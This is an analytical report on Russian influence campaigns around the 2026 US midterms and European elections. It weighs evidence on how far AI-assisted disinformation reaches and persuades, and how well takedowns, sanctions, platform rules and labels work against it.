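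### The videos about Talarico and Brown

Storm-1516's best-documented operation of the midterms targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. It began on 20 October, two weeks before the election. Two videos on X falsely accused him of sexual assault. In at least one of them, someone posing as his former student made the accusation to the camera.

NPR reported in detail how the story spread. The X account that posted it was about a month old and had few followers. Its profile listed the United States as its location, but X had marked the account as possibly hiding its location. Fifteen accounts that Linvill, the Clemson researcher, identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. All three had promoted Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other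 accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

The threat intelligence company Alethea counted about 857,000 views for one video in its first 24 hours. NBC News later reported more than 1.3 million for a single post. Nobody has shown that Storm-1516 inflated these numbers as Overload did, and the three large accounts had followers who could see the video. X's count doesn't measure how many viewers lived in Texas or how many watched for more than a moment.

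By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News.

The same story describes a video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The video imitated a newscast and used the names and photographs of his former staff. One of them, a former intern, said everything the video attributed to her was "completely made up". The influence campaign had already used the names of French journalists in a similar way. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) lists a third Senate candidate among the targets.

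Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, concluded that both videos were probably AI-generated or AI-altered. He called the one about Brown "a fairly low-tech fake". Linvill says Storm-1516 typically films a real actor and uses AI to replace the actor's face with another person's. Changing the face each time lets one actor play any number of witnesses without being recognisable. In three of the campaign's earlier operations, the same man could be recognised.

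If Linvill is right about the method, the Talarico story still needed a human actor, as well as three established accounts to spread it. Gordon argues that the Kremlin no longer needs a "troll factory" because chatbots can run its fake accounts. That may be true of the accounts that share and comment.

Linvill attributed the videos to Storm-1516 because of their style and because the accounts that shared them had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material. Graphika and Alethea reached the same conclusion. This is good evidence that Storm-1516 was responsible, but it doesn't show who in Russia ordered the videos. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and has denied interfering in earlier elections.

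### Warnings, and what became clear after the vote

Americans heard about these operations mainly from researchers, journalists and the two lawmakers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections, did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the new fakes. According to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), CNN reported two days before the vote that the channels for warning local election officials were at their weakest since 2016.

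Security companies also issued warnings. TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026) covers a report by Check Point Research, which had counted more than 5,000 new election-themed websites since January and warned of phishing pages, fake donation sites and Doppelganger's copies of news outlets. Although the report emphasizes Russia, the total is a poor guide to the size of the Russian campaign, because most people who build fake donation pages want money.

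Researchers had expected the operators to turn to ballots and vote counting around election day, as they had in Germany. False claims about the voting spread on 3 November without needing foreign operators to start them. Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026), another Associated Press report, describes a real fault in ballot scanners in Westchester County, New York, that led to baseless theories that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes. The local Republican congressman, who was seeking re-election, said there had been "no shenanigans".

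In Fulton County, Georgia, some voters reported text messages with false information about changes to polling places. Election watchdogs could not say who had sent them or whether the senders meant to deceive anyone. A resemblance to Russian operations is not enough reason to count such cases as Russian.

Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texans have elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The smear didn't prevent his win, but it may have lost him some votes, or won him some if it angered people. The Texas campaigns were the most expensive Senate campaigns in the country, so a couple of videos on X were a tiny part of what voters saw.

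An official public account of Russia's role in the 2026 midterms may take a long time. US intelligence agencies released their report on the 2022 midterms in December 2023. They finished the one on the 2024 election in 2025, but the press reported its main findings only in September 2026, citing anonymous sources. At the pace of the 2022 report, a public report on 2026 would appear in late 2027.

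### How the elections compare

Linvill told NPR that the operators had used the same methods in half a dozen European countries in the previous six months, with stories that made a candidate "seem degenerate, seem corrupt, seem incapable". The German and American cases support his account. The operators replaced Green ministers with Senate candidates but kept the sexual accusations, the corruption stories and the borrowed identities. Reusing a script with a different politician's name takes little work, which helps to explain how a campaign with limited staff can appear in so many elections.

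The campaigns differed most in how they reached voters. In the United States, researchers found the material mainly on X. Hungarians saw Facebook advertisements, Armenians saw Telegram channels, and Moldovans saw TikTok videos and posts on X, Facebook and Telegram. The American campaign may look larger than the Armenian one partly because more of it was on X, where researchers could see it.

Moldova is also the only one of the six where police and journalists publicly described a large offline operation during the campaign, with paid activists, suspected illegal party funding and alleged preparations for riots. It is a small, poor country near Russia, where a few million dollars can pay a noticeable share of the electorate. The same amount would have little effect in Texas. In richer and more distant countries, Russia may rely on fake videos because they are what it can afford, more than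 because it prefers them.

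## Do the campaigns reach people and change their minds?

Output, views, belief and behaviour are four different things, though people who discuss influence operations often conflate them. Output is what the operators publish, and views are how many times a platform records that a person or program has opened it. Belief is whether the material changes what people think, and behaviour is whether they then act differently, such as by sharing it, giving money or changing their vote. Most published figures cover output and views because these are easy to count, but voters and governments care mainly about belief and behaviour.

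*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Both are necessary, so the overall effect can be estimated by multiplying the share of people who receive the message by the share of those who accept it. For example, a false story that reaches 2% of voters and convinces 5% of those it reaches has changed the mind of one voter in a thousand.

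Belief can also change without much effect on behaviour, so researchers have to measure the two separately. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, participants believed it substantially more afterwards, though a later correction reversed the change. The conversations had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour after conversations with AI.

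### What a view count includes

The apparent size of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election depends heavily on the measure used. Twitter counted 288 million views of Russian posts between 1 September and 15 November 2016, but only 1.4 million direct interactions such as likes and retweets. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the posts in their feeds over eight months. In their sample, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and in the last month before the vote, the median user had no Russian posts in their feed in a given week.

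Operation Overload was apparently using bots to inflate its engagement numbers well before the 2026 midterms. *Stolen voices* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports that the likes and shares on Overload's posts all arrived within a single minute, shortly after each post went online. ISD's follow-up, *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), describes a TikTok post with nearly ten times as many likes as views, which an ordinary audience could hardly produce.

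Views by real people can mislead too. Someone who watches a clip three times may count as three views. Platforms also count views by fact-checkers documenting a fake and by users who share it to mock it, along with views by people who believe it.

View counts can overstate how many people a campaign reached. In a hypothetical case, a fake video about a German minister shows a million views, but bots produced half of them and each real viewer opened the video twice, so 250,000 people saw it. If a fifth of them live in Germany, the video reached 50,000 Germans, some of whom were journalists or researchers. Outsiders can rarely find out the real proportions. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out people who saw screenshots or copies on other platforms, or heard a politician repeat the claim on television.

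### One success in 135

ISD examined 135 pieces of content that Overload posted on X between January and March 2025, and 134 of them drew little attention from real users. The exception was a video with the logo of E! News, an American entertainment channel. It falsely claimed that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid Hollywood actors, including Angelina Jolie and Ben Stiller, to visit Ukraine and make President Zelenskyy more popular.

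*A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) describes how the ring's video about USAID spread. An anonymous X account with more than 700,000 followers posted the video on 5 February, and Elon Musk, who had 220 million followers, reposted it. The video passed 4.2 million views.

Neither the average nor the median describes this campaign's reach well. Even if the other 134 items had drawn no views, the average would be about 31,000, which is typical of neither the failed items nor the successful video. The median item had almost no real audience, and the median would be the same if the successful video had drawn 400 million views. How often an item succeeds and how large its audience is when it does are more useful measures.

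A single success is weak evidence of how often successes occur. If every item had the same chance, the result would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about one success in 5,000 items to one in 25. For the more than 700 videos Overload made in 2025, that would mean anywhere from almost no successes to nearly 30. The lower part of that range seems more likely, because ISD's follow-up found no notable engagement from real users among the posts still online from April to June, although platforms had removed most of the sample by then.

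Joseph Bodnar of ISD told Oremus and Jiménez that the operators would count one successful video in 100 as a win. AI helps them by making each attempt cheaper, but some attempts have a better chance of success than others. Musk was already posting attacks on USAID when the video appeared, and Linvill, the Clemson researcher, says the operators had first placed it with pro-Russian influencers who had real followers.

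The video was also less outlandish than most of Overload's material. Users mostly ignored Overload's fake assassination plots and accusations of paedophilia, and posting twice as many would probably not have doubled the chance of success.

The view count also doesn't show what effect the successful video had. According to Oremus and Jiménez, Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had already dismantled USAID when Musk was posting about it. The video may have persuaded some people that this was right, or pleased those who already thought so. Musk's repost shows that a powerful person spread the story, but it isn't evidence that the story changed a decision.

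### Did AI make the articles more convincing?

DCWeekly was a fake American news site that helped spread the story about Zelenskyy's yachts. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from RT and the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, with small changes. On 20 September its operators began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles. A disclaimer left in one of the first rewritten articles identified the model as GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after the switch.

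The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. They used that period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect of AI.

The range of topics also widened, and a statistical measure of variety rose by about half, from 0.29 to 0.45. The site drew on more sources, including Fox News and Russian state media, and paid more attention to guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

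To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans using twenty articles about the invasion of Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Respondents read the material and said how far they agreed with its main claim. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

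AI therefore let DCWeekly publish more articles on more subjects while keeping them about as convincing as before, which is useful to a propagandist. A newer model might make them more convincing. The survey can't show how many people the site influenced, because the researchers recruited the readers.

### Russian posts and the 2016 vote

Eady and colleagues studied Russian material that people came across in their own feeds. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign, asked them afterwards how they had voted, and collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts they followed. They checked whether opinions changed differently among users with more Russian posts in their feeds than among other users.

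They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight issues, in how polarised people thought the candidates were, or in voting. Their model predicted that the exposure had reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. This range rules out a large effect on the sample as a whole, but not a tiny one. A tiny effect can matter in a close race such as Wisconsin's, which Trump won by 0.77 points.

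The pattern of exposure helps explain the result. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of them would have voted for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

The study was observational, so people who saw more Russian posts may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also couldn't tell which posts in a feed the user had read. They studied only Twitter posts, which leaves out Facebook and the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. People wrote the Internet Research Agency's posts years before today's AI models existed. The results are a good reason to doubt that ordinary exposure to Russian posts changes many votes, but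 they can't rule out that a different campaign could.

### What AI can do in a conversation

Current AI models are much better at persuading people than those results might suggest, provided people talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

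The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were bad at spotting false claims. That is worrying because a propagandist can add false claims to raise the total.

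Most of the AI's effect faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

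A fake news article, like any fixed message, can't respond to a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, depending on the model. Those figures imply the fixed message still moved people by about 7 points, although the participants had agreed to read it.

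Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

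The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into a debate. The open conversation concentrated on one subject, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise it, as a real propagandist's would. The groups therefore probably received very different amounts of persuasion, so the comparison doesn't necessarily show that people resist hidden arguments better than open ones.

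The studies resemble a fake news site in different ways:

| Study | What people saw | How they came to it | Main difference from a fake news site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wack and colleagues | Real DCWeekly articles | In a survey | The readers didn't have to find the site |
| Eady and colleagues | Real Russian posts | In their own Twitter feeds | Mostly short posts, years before current AI |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Fixed AI-written messages | In a survey | Arguments about policy, with no fake newspaper |
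| Hackenburg and colleagues | Text conversations with AI | In a paid study | The AI could respond to each person |
| Velez and colleagues | Covert arguments from a chatbot | While using it over eight weeks | People were already using the source regularly |

Wack and colleagues tested the most realistic text, and Eady and colleagues studied the most realistic exposure. None of the studies examined text written by a current AI model, published on a fake newspaper site and read by people who found it on their own.

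They also provide little evidence about invented events. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. When Storm-1516 claimed that Chancellor Merz's plane had injured an airport worker, it offered no argument about policy. Readers might accept such a story more easily than they would change a political opinion, since they need only trust what looks like a newspaper. But they may still vote for Merz even if they believe the story.

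Most of the fakes reach few people, which limits their effect however persuasive they are. If an article reached 2% of voters and moved them by 7 points, as the fixed messages did with survey participants, opinion across the whole electorate would shift by 0.14 points, and some of that shift would soon fade.

### What contractors tell their clients

Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University, one of the best-known sceptics, studied the files that leaked from the Social Design Agency in 2024. He wrote about them in "The Lies Russia Tells Itself" for *Foreign Affairs*, an article that Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) discussed for the website Lawfare. Rid argues that contractors exaggerate their success to the officials who pay them, and that Western reports give the campaigns publicity they couldn't get by themselves.

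The leaked files contain good evidence for the first point. SDA reported 33.9 million social media comments for the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day, according to a commentary by Olga Lautman that autumn for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The figure measures output and doesn't show whether anyone read the comments. In another document, SDA said that people around the world saw the far right's gains in the European Parliament elections as a success for Russian propaganda. The claim suited a contractor because it didn't require evidence that the propaganda had won any votes.

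Lautman takes the opposite view, that disinformation is cheap and works. One SDA executive wrote that public opinion in the target countries was gradually moving towards reducing or ending support for Ukraine. Lautman concedes that the remark may be self-serving but thinks it contains some truth. Opinion may well have moved, but a long and expensive war could have caused that on its own.

Government policy doesn't show whether the campaigns change minds either. Germany, which SDA had decided to focus on, became Ukraine's largest military donor in the same year that American aid almost disappeared. A contractor could make its campaigns look effective by reporting only the American figure.

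Rid's second point, about publicity, also has some support. SDA's staff kept a list of publications about Doppelganger, and Overload's operators send their own fakes to fact-checkers. In its follow-up, ISD recommended reporting on Overload only when it attracts a notable real audience, changes its methods or leaves enough data to help platforms and users recognise it. ISD warned that frequent reports on weak campaigns can make them look more influential and show their material to new people.

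That was a change of emphasis from two months earlier, when Bodnar stressed how little success the operators needed. The two positions are compatible, because someone still has to monitor the failures to notice a success. Reporters can also describe a method without repeating every false story, so the argument about publicity is a better reason to be selective than to stop reporting.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. Such evidence may be hard to find because the campaigns are covert. ISD analyst Olga Tokariuk called fake videos of Ukrainian refugees "no longer marginal" but warned that their effect on politics is always difficult to prove. Still, if the campaigns were changing opinion as much as AI does in the laboratory, at least some of the effect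 would probably show up in surveys like the one by Eady and colleagues.

### Politicians and lost trust

Those who take the campaigns more seriously can agree that most fakes fail. David Salvo of the Alliance for Securing Democracy says an operation needs only one piece of content "to strike gold", and cites Musk's repost as an example. He adds that many Russian accounts had little effect on their own in 2016, but one reached millions of Americans with help from prominent users and mainstream media.

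The best evidence that the campaigns matter concerns politicians. Wack and colleagues report that members of the US Congress repeated the story about Zelenskyy's yachts, as did tens of thousands of social media users. Eady and colleagues' survey of ordinary voters does little to counter this, because it couldn't measure the effect of a legislator using a false story in a debate about aid. A few hundred people decide whether Congress sends weapons to Ukraine, so a campaign could matter without changing public opinion.

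Sceptics can reply that these politicians probably opposed the aid already. JD Vance used the yacht story to explain a position he already held, and Musk was already attacking USAID. In such cases the fakes gave them an extra argument, which can still help them win over colleagues or reassure supporters, so the objection weakens the evidence but doesn't refute it. Showing that the yacht story mattered would require finding a legislator who changed their vote after hearing it, and the studies of DCWeekly and Overload identify none.

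Other effects might build up slowly. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) says many studies have found that repetition powerfully affects how audiences perceive claims. It also cites long-term media research, including a study of tabloid newspapers and hostility to the EU in England. But most fake sites have hardly any regular readers, unlike tabloids, which people choose to buy. Velez and colleagues' experiment is a closer test of quiet repetition, and its effect was very small. However, it lasted only eight weeks, which is short compared with years of propaganda, and its chatbot argued about only one policy.

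Bodnar suggests that the fakes may harm the organisations they imitate. A viewer fooled by a video with a broadcaster's logo may doubt that broadcaster's next genuine report. This could happen even if the viewer rejects the video's story about Ukraine, so experiments that measure only political opinions would not detect it. Overload imitated more than 80 organisations in three months, most often the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

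Public fear of Russian interference may do similar damage. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result. That is plausible, but their survey didn't test it. ISD likewise counted the borrowed logos but didn't measure trust in the organisations they belong to. Researchers could test Bodnar's idea by asking the same people how much they trust Deutsche Welle before they see one of the fakes and again several months later.

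## What is being done against the campaigns, and does it work?

A countermeasure can help without ending a campaign, by shrinking its audience or forcing its operators to spend time and money on staying online. But companies and governments mostly report what they have removed, blocked or sanctioned, and rarely show whether fewer people saw the material afterwards.

### Removing accounts and channels

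To remove an influence operation, a platform's investigators look for signs that supposedly separate accounts have the same owner, then close the whole group.

The removals listed in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) add up to 2,018 Russia-linked YouTube channels, and Google removed another 2,083 in the following three months. Nearly two-thirds of these channels were linked to what Google calls "a Russian consulting firm".

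| Month of 2026 | Consulting-firm channels removed |
|---|---|
| January | 867 |
| February | 436 |
| March | 80 |
| April | 505 |
| May | 224 |
| June | 463 |

The number rose again in April, though in March Google might have appeared to be winning. By April 2022, Huntley had already listed 138 channels linked to a Russian consulting firm, but Google hasn't said whether it is the same firm. The bulletins don't report how many people watched the channels. Google may have closed most of them before they had any viewers, in which case the removals work well even though Google has to keep making them.

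Meta publishes more. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives follower numbers, and the company shares technical traces that outsiders can use to look for the same operators elsewhere. Every network in the report used generative AI in some form, but Meta still found them through their behaviour. That is encouraging, although Meta can't count the networks it missed.

Judging by follower numbers, removals seem to work best against crude operations. Meta's systems typically block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. But a network run from France and Spain, probably by freelancers working for Russians, had about 184,200 followers on its pages when Meta removed it. It had attracted people in France and French-speaking Africa with harmless patriotic advertisements before showing them political posts.

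Another weakness of AI companies' bans is that a banned operator can switch to another company's model or run one privately, as CopyCop's operators very likely do. The intelligence that Anthropic and its competitors share after a ban may be more useful than the ban itself. Public exposure can also help, as it did when Stop News largely gave up AI images.

### Doppelganger after the seizure of 32 domains

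In a domain seizure, a court order transfers control of a web address to the government. The United States seized addresses from Doppelganger on 4 September 2024, and visitors to them then saw an FBI notice. But the operators still had their articles and staff, so they needed only new addresses to resume publishing.

After the US government seized Doppelganger websites, DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacements, most of them online within 24 hours. The operators had moved old articles to the new sites and kept publishing at the same pace, though DFRLab found no sign that the articles spread widely on social media.

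Journalists disrupted the campaign more by pursuing its suppliers. *Doppelganger* (Bernhard, Hock and Thust, 2024) describes a "cloaking" service that sent readers in the target country to a fake article while showing a platform's moderators a harmless page. When the reporters contacted the service's owner, who was in Ukraine, in late October, he said he opposed any propaganda against his country. He cut the customer off, after which most of the campaign's links on X stopped working.

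The reporters also sent a German company a list of 28 addresses that Doppelganger had registered through it. The company blocked them, and by 7 November the campaign's main sites were offline.

This lasted only a few weeks. Nazari and Frühwirth report in *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* that the links began working again at the end of November. The operators had kept posting the links while they were dead, which suggests that nobody in charge was checking whether readers could open the articles.

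| Date | What happened to Doppelganger |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2024 | The United States seizes 32 addresses |
| Within about a day | Most of the twelve replacement sites appear |
| Late October 2024 | The cloaking service drops the campaign, and most links on X fail |
| 7 November 2024 | The main replacement sites go offline |
| Late November 2024 | Links on X begin to work again |
| Late January 2026 | Activity on Meta's platforms stops for more than a month |
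| March 2026 | The campaign returns, aiming at Hungary before its election |
| Late May 2026 | It goes back to France and Germany |

Meta doesn't explain the pause in early 2026, which may have had more to do with a contract or a budget than with the defenders' actions. But the quality of the campaign did decline. Since late 2024, its main operation on Meta's platforms has consisted of advertisements with a few words over a picture and no link to a website, so it no longer sends Facebook users to the copies of newspapers it is known for. Smaller offshoots still link to invented news sites, but the pages of one that Meta removed had only about 1,300 followers.

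Sadowski and Wahlstrom argue that Russia's influence ecosystem is "resilient to limited scope disruptions" because its parts support one another. Doppelganger did recover from disruptions, but its history offers little support for that explanation. Its operators registered new addresses and found another way to redirect readers, and there is no sign that hackers or state media helped them. A simpler explanation is that someone kept paying the contractors, who could easily replace what they had lost.

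Defenders have to disrupt many parts of a campaign at once if those parts sustain one another, but should concentrate on the sellers if it survives because it can always buy what it needs. In 2024 one cloaking service's decision disrupted Doppelganger for longer than the seizure of 32 addresses had. Qurium's *When Kehr meets VexTrio* reports that hosting and connectivity companies had also dropped the campaign after an exposé that July, which forced it to rebuild much of its infrastructure.

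### RT after the EU ban

Google's explanation fits RT better. After the EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022, other parts of the ecosystem, including the Pravda network, kept distributing their material.

The ban still drove away most of the outlets' ordinary visitors. ISD's *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union* (2022) found that visits to Sputnik's French site collapsed and that traffic to RT's sites fell worldwide. These figures exaggerate the loss if some readers moved to copies of the sites that the researchers didn't count.

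*Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the EU's ban on Russian outlets changed what people posted. The researchers collected 775,616 English-language tweets about the war and scored each by whether its wording was closer to that of Russian or Ukrainian officials. They compared users in five EU countries with users in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had not yet banned the outlets.

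After the ban, the average pro-Russian slant fell by 63% among users who had replied to or retweeted RT or Sputnik, and by 17% among other users. But the effect on the first group faded within days and was too small to distinguish from zero by the second week. The study ends there because Britain introduced its own ban in the third week.

Caesmann and colleagues suspected that the ban's effect faded in the EU because other accounts made up for the lost material. The number of accounts posting pro-Russian material did grow in the EU, but it grew faster outside, so new accounts can't explain the fading. The accounts that had been most active before the ban may have posted more in response, though there were too few of them to be sure. This modestly supports Google's idea that the parts of the ecosystem compensate for one another.

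The ban is also poorly enforced. ISD's *Holding the line* (2025) tested 58 addresses belonging to sanctioned outlets through 18 internet providers in six EU countries. The providers blocked 247 of the 1,044 attempts, or 24%. German providers did best, blocking about half of the addresses. Slovak providers blocked none, because the country's legal power to block them had expired in 2022. EU sanctions name the outlets but don't list their web addresses, so providers have to work out for themselves what to block.

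Five of the sites each had more than 50,000 monthly visitors from Germany, even though Germany's blocking is relatively good. Most of the others had fewer than 1,000 from any of the six countries. The ban seems to have removed the casual audience, but people who look for a way in can still find one. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* reports that a Telegram channel for RT's German service openly mocked the ban with a Soviet cartoon called "Well, Just You Wait!"

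### Sanctions on people and companies

Sanctions freeze a person's assets and bar Europeans from giving them money. On 15 December 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) added John Mark Dougan to the EU sanctions list for running CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516. The decision cites reports that link Dougan to Russian military intelligence but doesn't reproduce their evidence.

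Storm-1516 did not noticeably slow down. Huet and colleagues counted 30 of its false claims about France and Germany in 2025, or two and a half a month, and four in the first two months of 2026, or two a month. That difference is too small to show a slowdown, and the broader count that Meduza reported shows output doubling. A European asset freeze probably causes few problems for Dougan, who lives in Moscow.

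More than a year after the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA) in 2023, Doppelganger's operators could still register addresses through a company in Germany. The sanctions should have been more useful, because Doppelganger depended on European companies. But most of the Western suppliers told Bernhard and colleagues that they hadn't known who their customer was. Sanctions can't stop a company from serving a client it doesn't recognise, so they work much better when someone tells the company who the client is, as the reporters did.

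By April 2026 the EU had sanctioned 69 people and 19 organisations over Russia's destabilising activities, according to Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation*. Etienne Soula of the Alliance for Securing Democracy said in 2025 that it was an open question whether such measures were enough to deter the Kremlin, and nothing in Storm-1516's output since then suggests that they were.

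The decision that listed Dougan also raises a serious free speech problem. It names Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel, as a "mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda". The stated reasons are that he regularly appears on pro-Russian programmes and spreads conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Ukraine arranged its own invasion to join NATO. His entry doesn't mention fake accounts, false identities or secret payments.

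Baud's claim about Ukraine is absurd, but he made it openly. An asset freeze also does far more harm to Baud, who lives in Brussels, than to Dougan. People on the list can challenge their listing in the EU's courts, which is some protection, but only after the sanctions have taken effect. The EU has a much stronger case for punishing covert operators than for punishing commentators, and it weakens that case by putting both on one list.

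### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must act on illegal content and reduce wider risks, including risks to elections, or face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission said in May 2024 that platforms may not carry material from sanctioned organisations such as SDA, so nobody has to prove that a Doppelganger post is false before a platform removes it.

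Nazari and Frühwirth still found 959 Doppelganger posts on X between 3 November and 4 December 2024. They saw no sign that X had acted on their earlier reports, even though the links led through the same few servers and should have been easy to track. In another test, which the Alliance for Securing Democracy mentioned in July 2025, X removed only one of 125 reported items that broke EU sanctions.

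Meta has the same legal duties as X and blocks most of Doppelganger's advertisements, so the law alone can't explain what the platforms do. Much depends on whether a company wants to act or expects a penalty if it doesn't. X can act when it chooses to, as it did within two days against some of the accounts that spread the false story about James Talarico.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the DSA, for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and failing to give researchers access to data. None of these directly concerned Russian operations, though better access to data would make those operations easier to study. The Trump administration treated the law as censorship, and later that month it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

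### Labels, fact-checks and warnings

Some AI companies put hidden watermarks in the images and audio their models produce. Camera makers and news organisations can also attach a signed record of where a file came from. Either can confirm a file's origin, but a file with neither may be real or fake. Operators who run their own models have no reason to add watermarks, and watermarks would not help against forged emails or a hired actor reading a script. Signed records could be more useful against Operation Overload, because viewers could check whether a video with a broadcaster's logo came from that broadcaster. Few viewers are likely to do this themselves, so platforms would probably have to do it for them.

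There is a little evidence about a simpler label, which marks accounts as state media. Twitter (now X) removed these labels in April 2023, and NewsGuard found that engagement with English-language posts from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets rose by 70% over the next 90 days. Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended some of these accounts, so removing the labels may explain only part of the increase.

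Even fast fact-checks and official denials can fail to stop a story. France's foreign ministry runs an X account, French Response, to answer foreign disinformation. The account denied the false story linking Macron to Jeffrey Epstein, but the claim kept spreading even after the fake site had closed. Some later viewers may have known from the denial that the claim was false, but view counts don't measure that.

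Governments have good reason to ignore Overload's many failures, because responding could publicise a fake that few people have seen. That reason is weak when a claim already has a million views. Warning people in advance about a campaign's methods is less likely to publicise a fake. Before France's local elections in March 2026, VIGINUM issued a guide to help local politicians recognise campaigns like Storm-1516, but nobody has published evidence of whether it helped.

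American officials once exposed these operations quickly. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials said within hours that it was fake, and the FBI and two other federal agencies publicly blamed Russia the next day, well before the election.

### What the United States closed

In 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut back the main federal offices that did this work.

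| Office | Its work | What happened in 2025 | The administration's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February | To free staff for more pressing work and prevent political abuse |
| Election misinformation staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped election officials answer false claims | The agency put them on leave in February | It had strayed from cybersecurity into policing speech |
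| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Tracked and exposed campaigns abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April | It cost over $50 million a year and had helped to censor Americans |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | Coordinated the agencies' assessments | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August that it would wind down | It duplicated other offices' work and had served to justify censorship |

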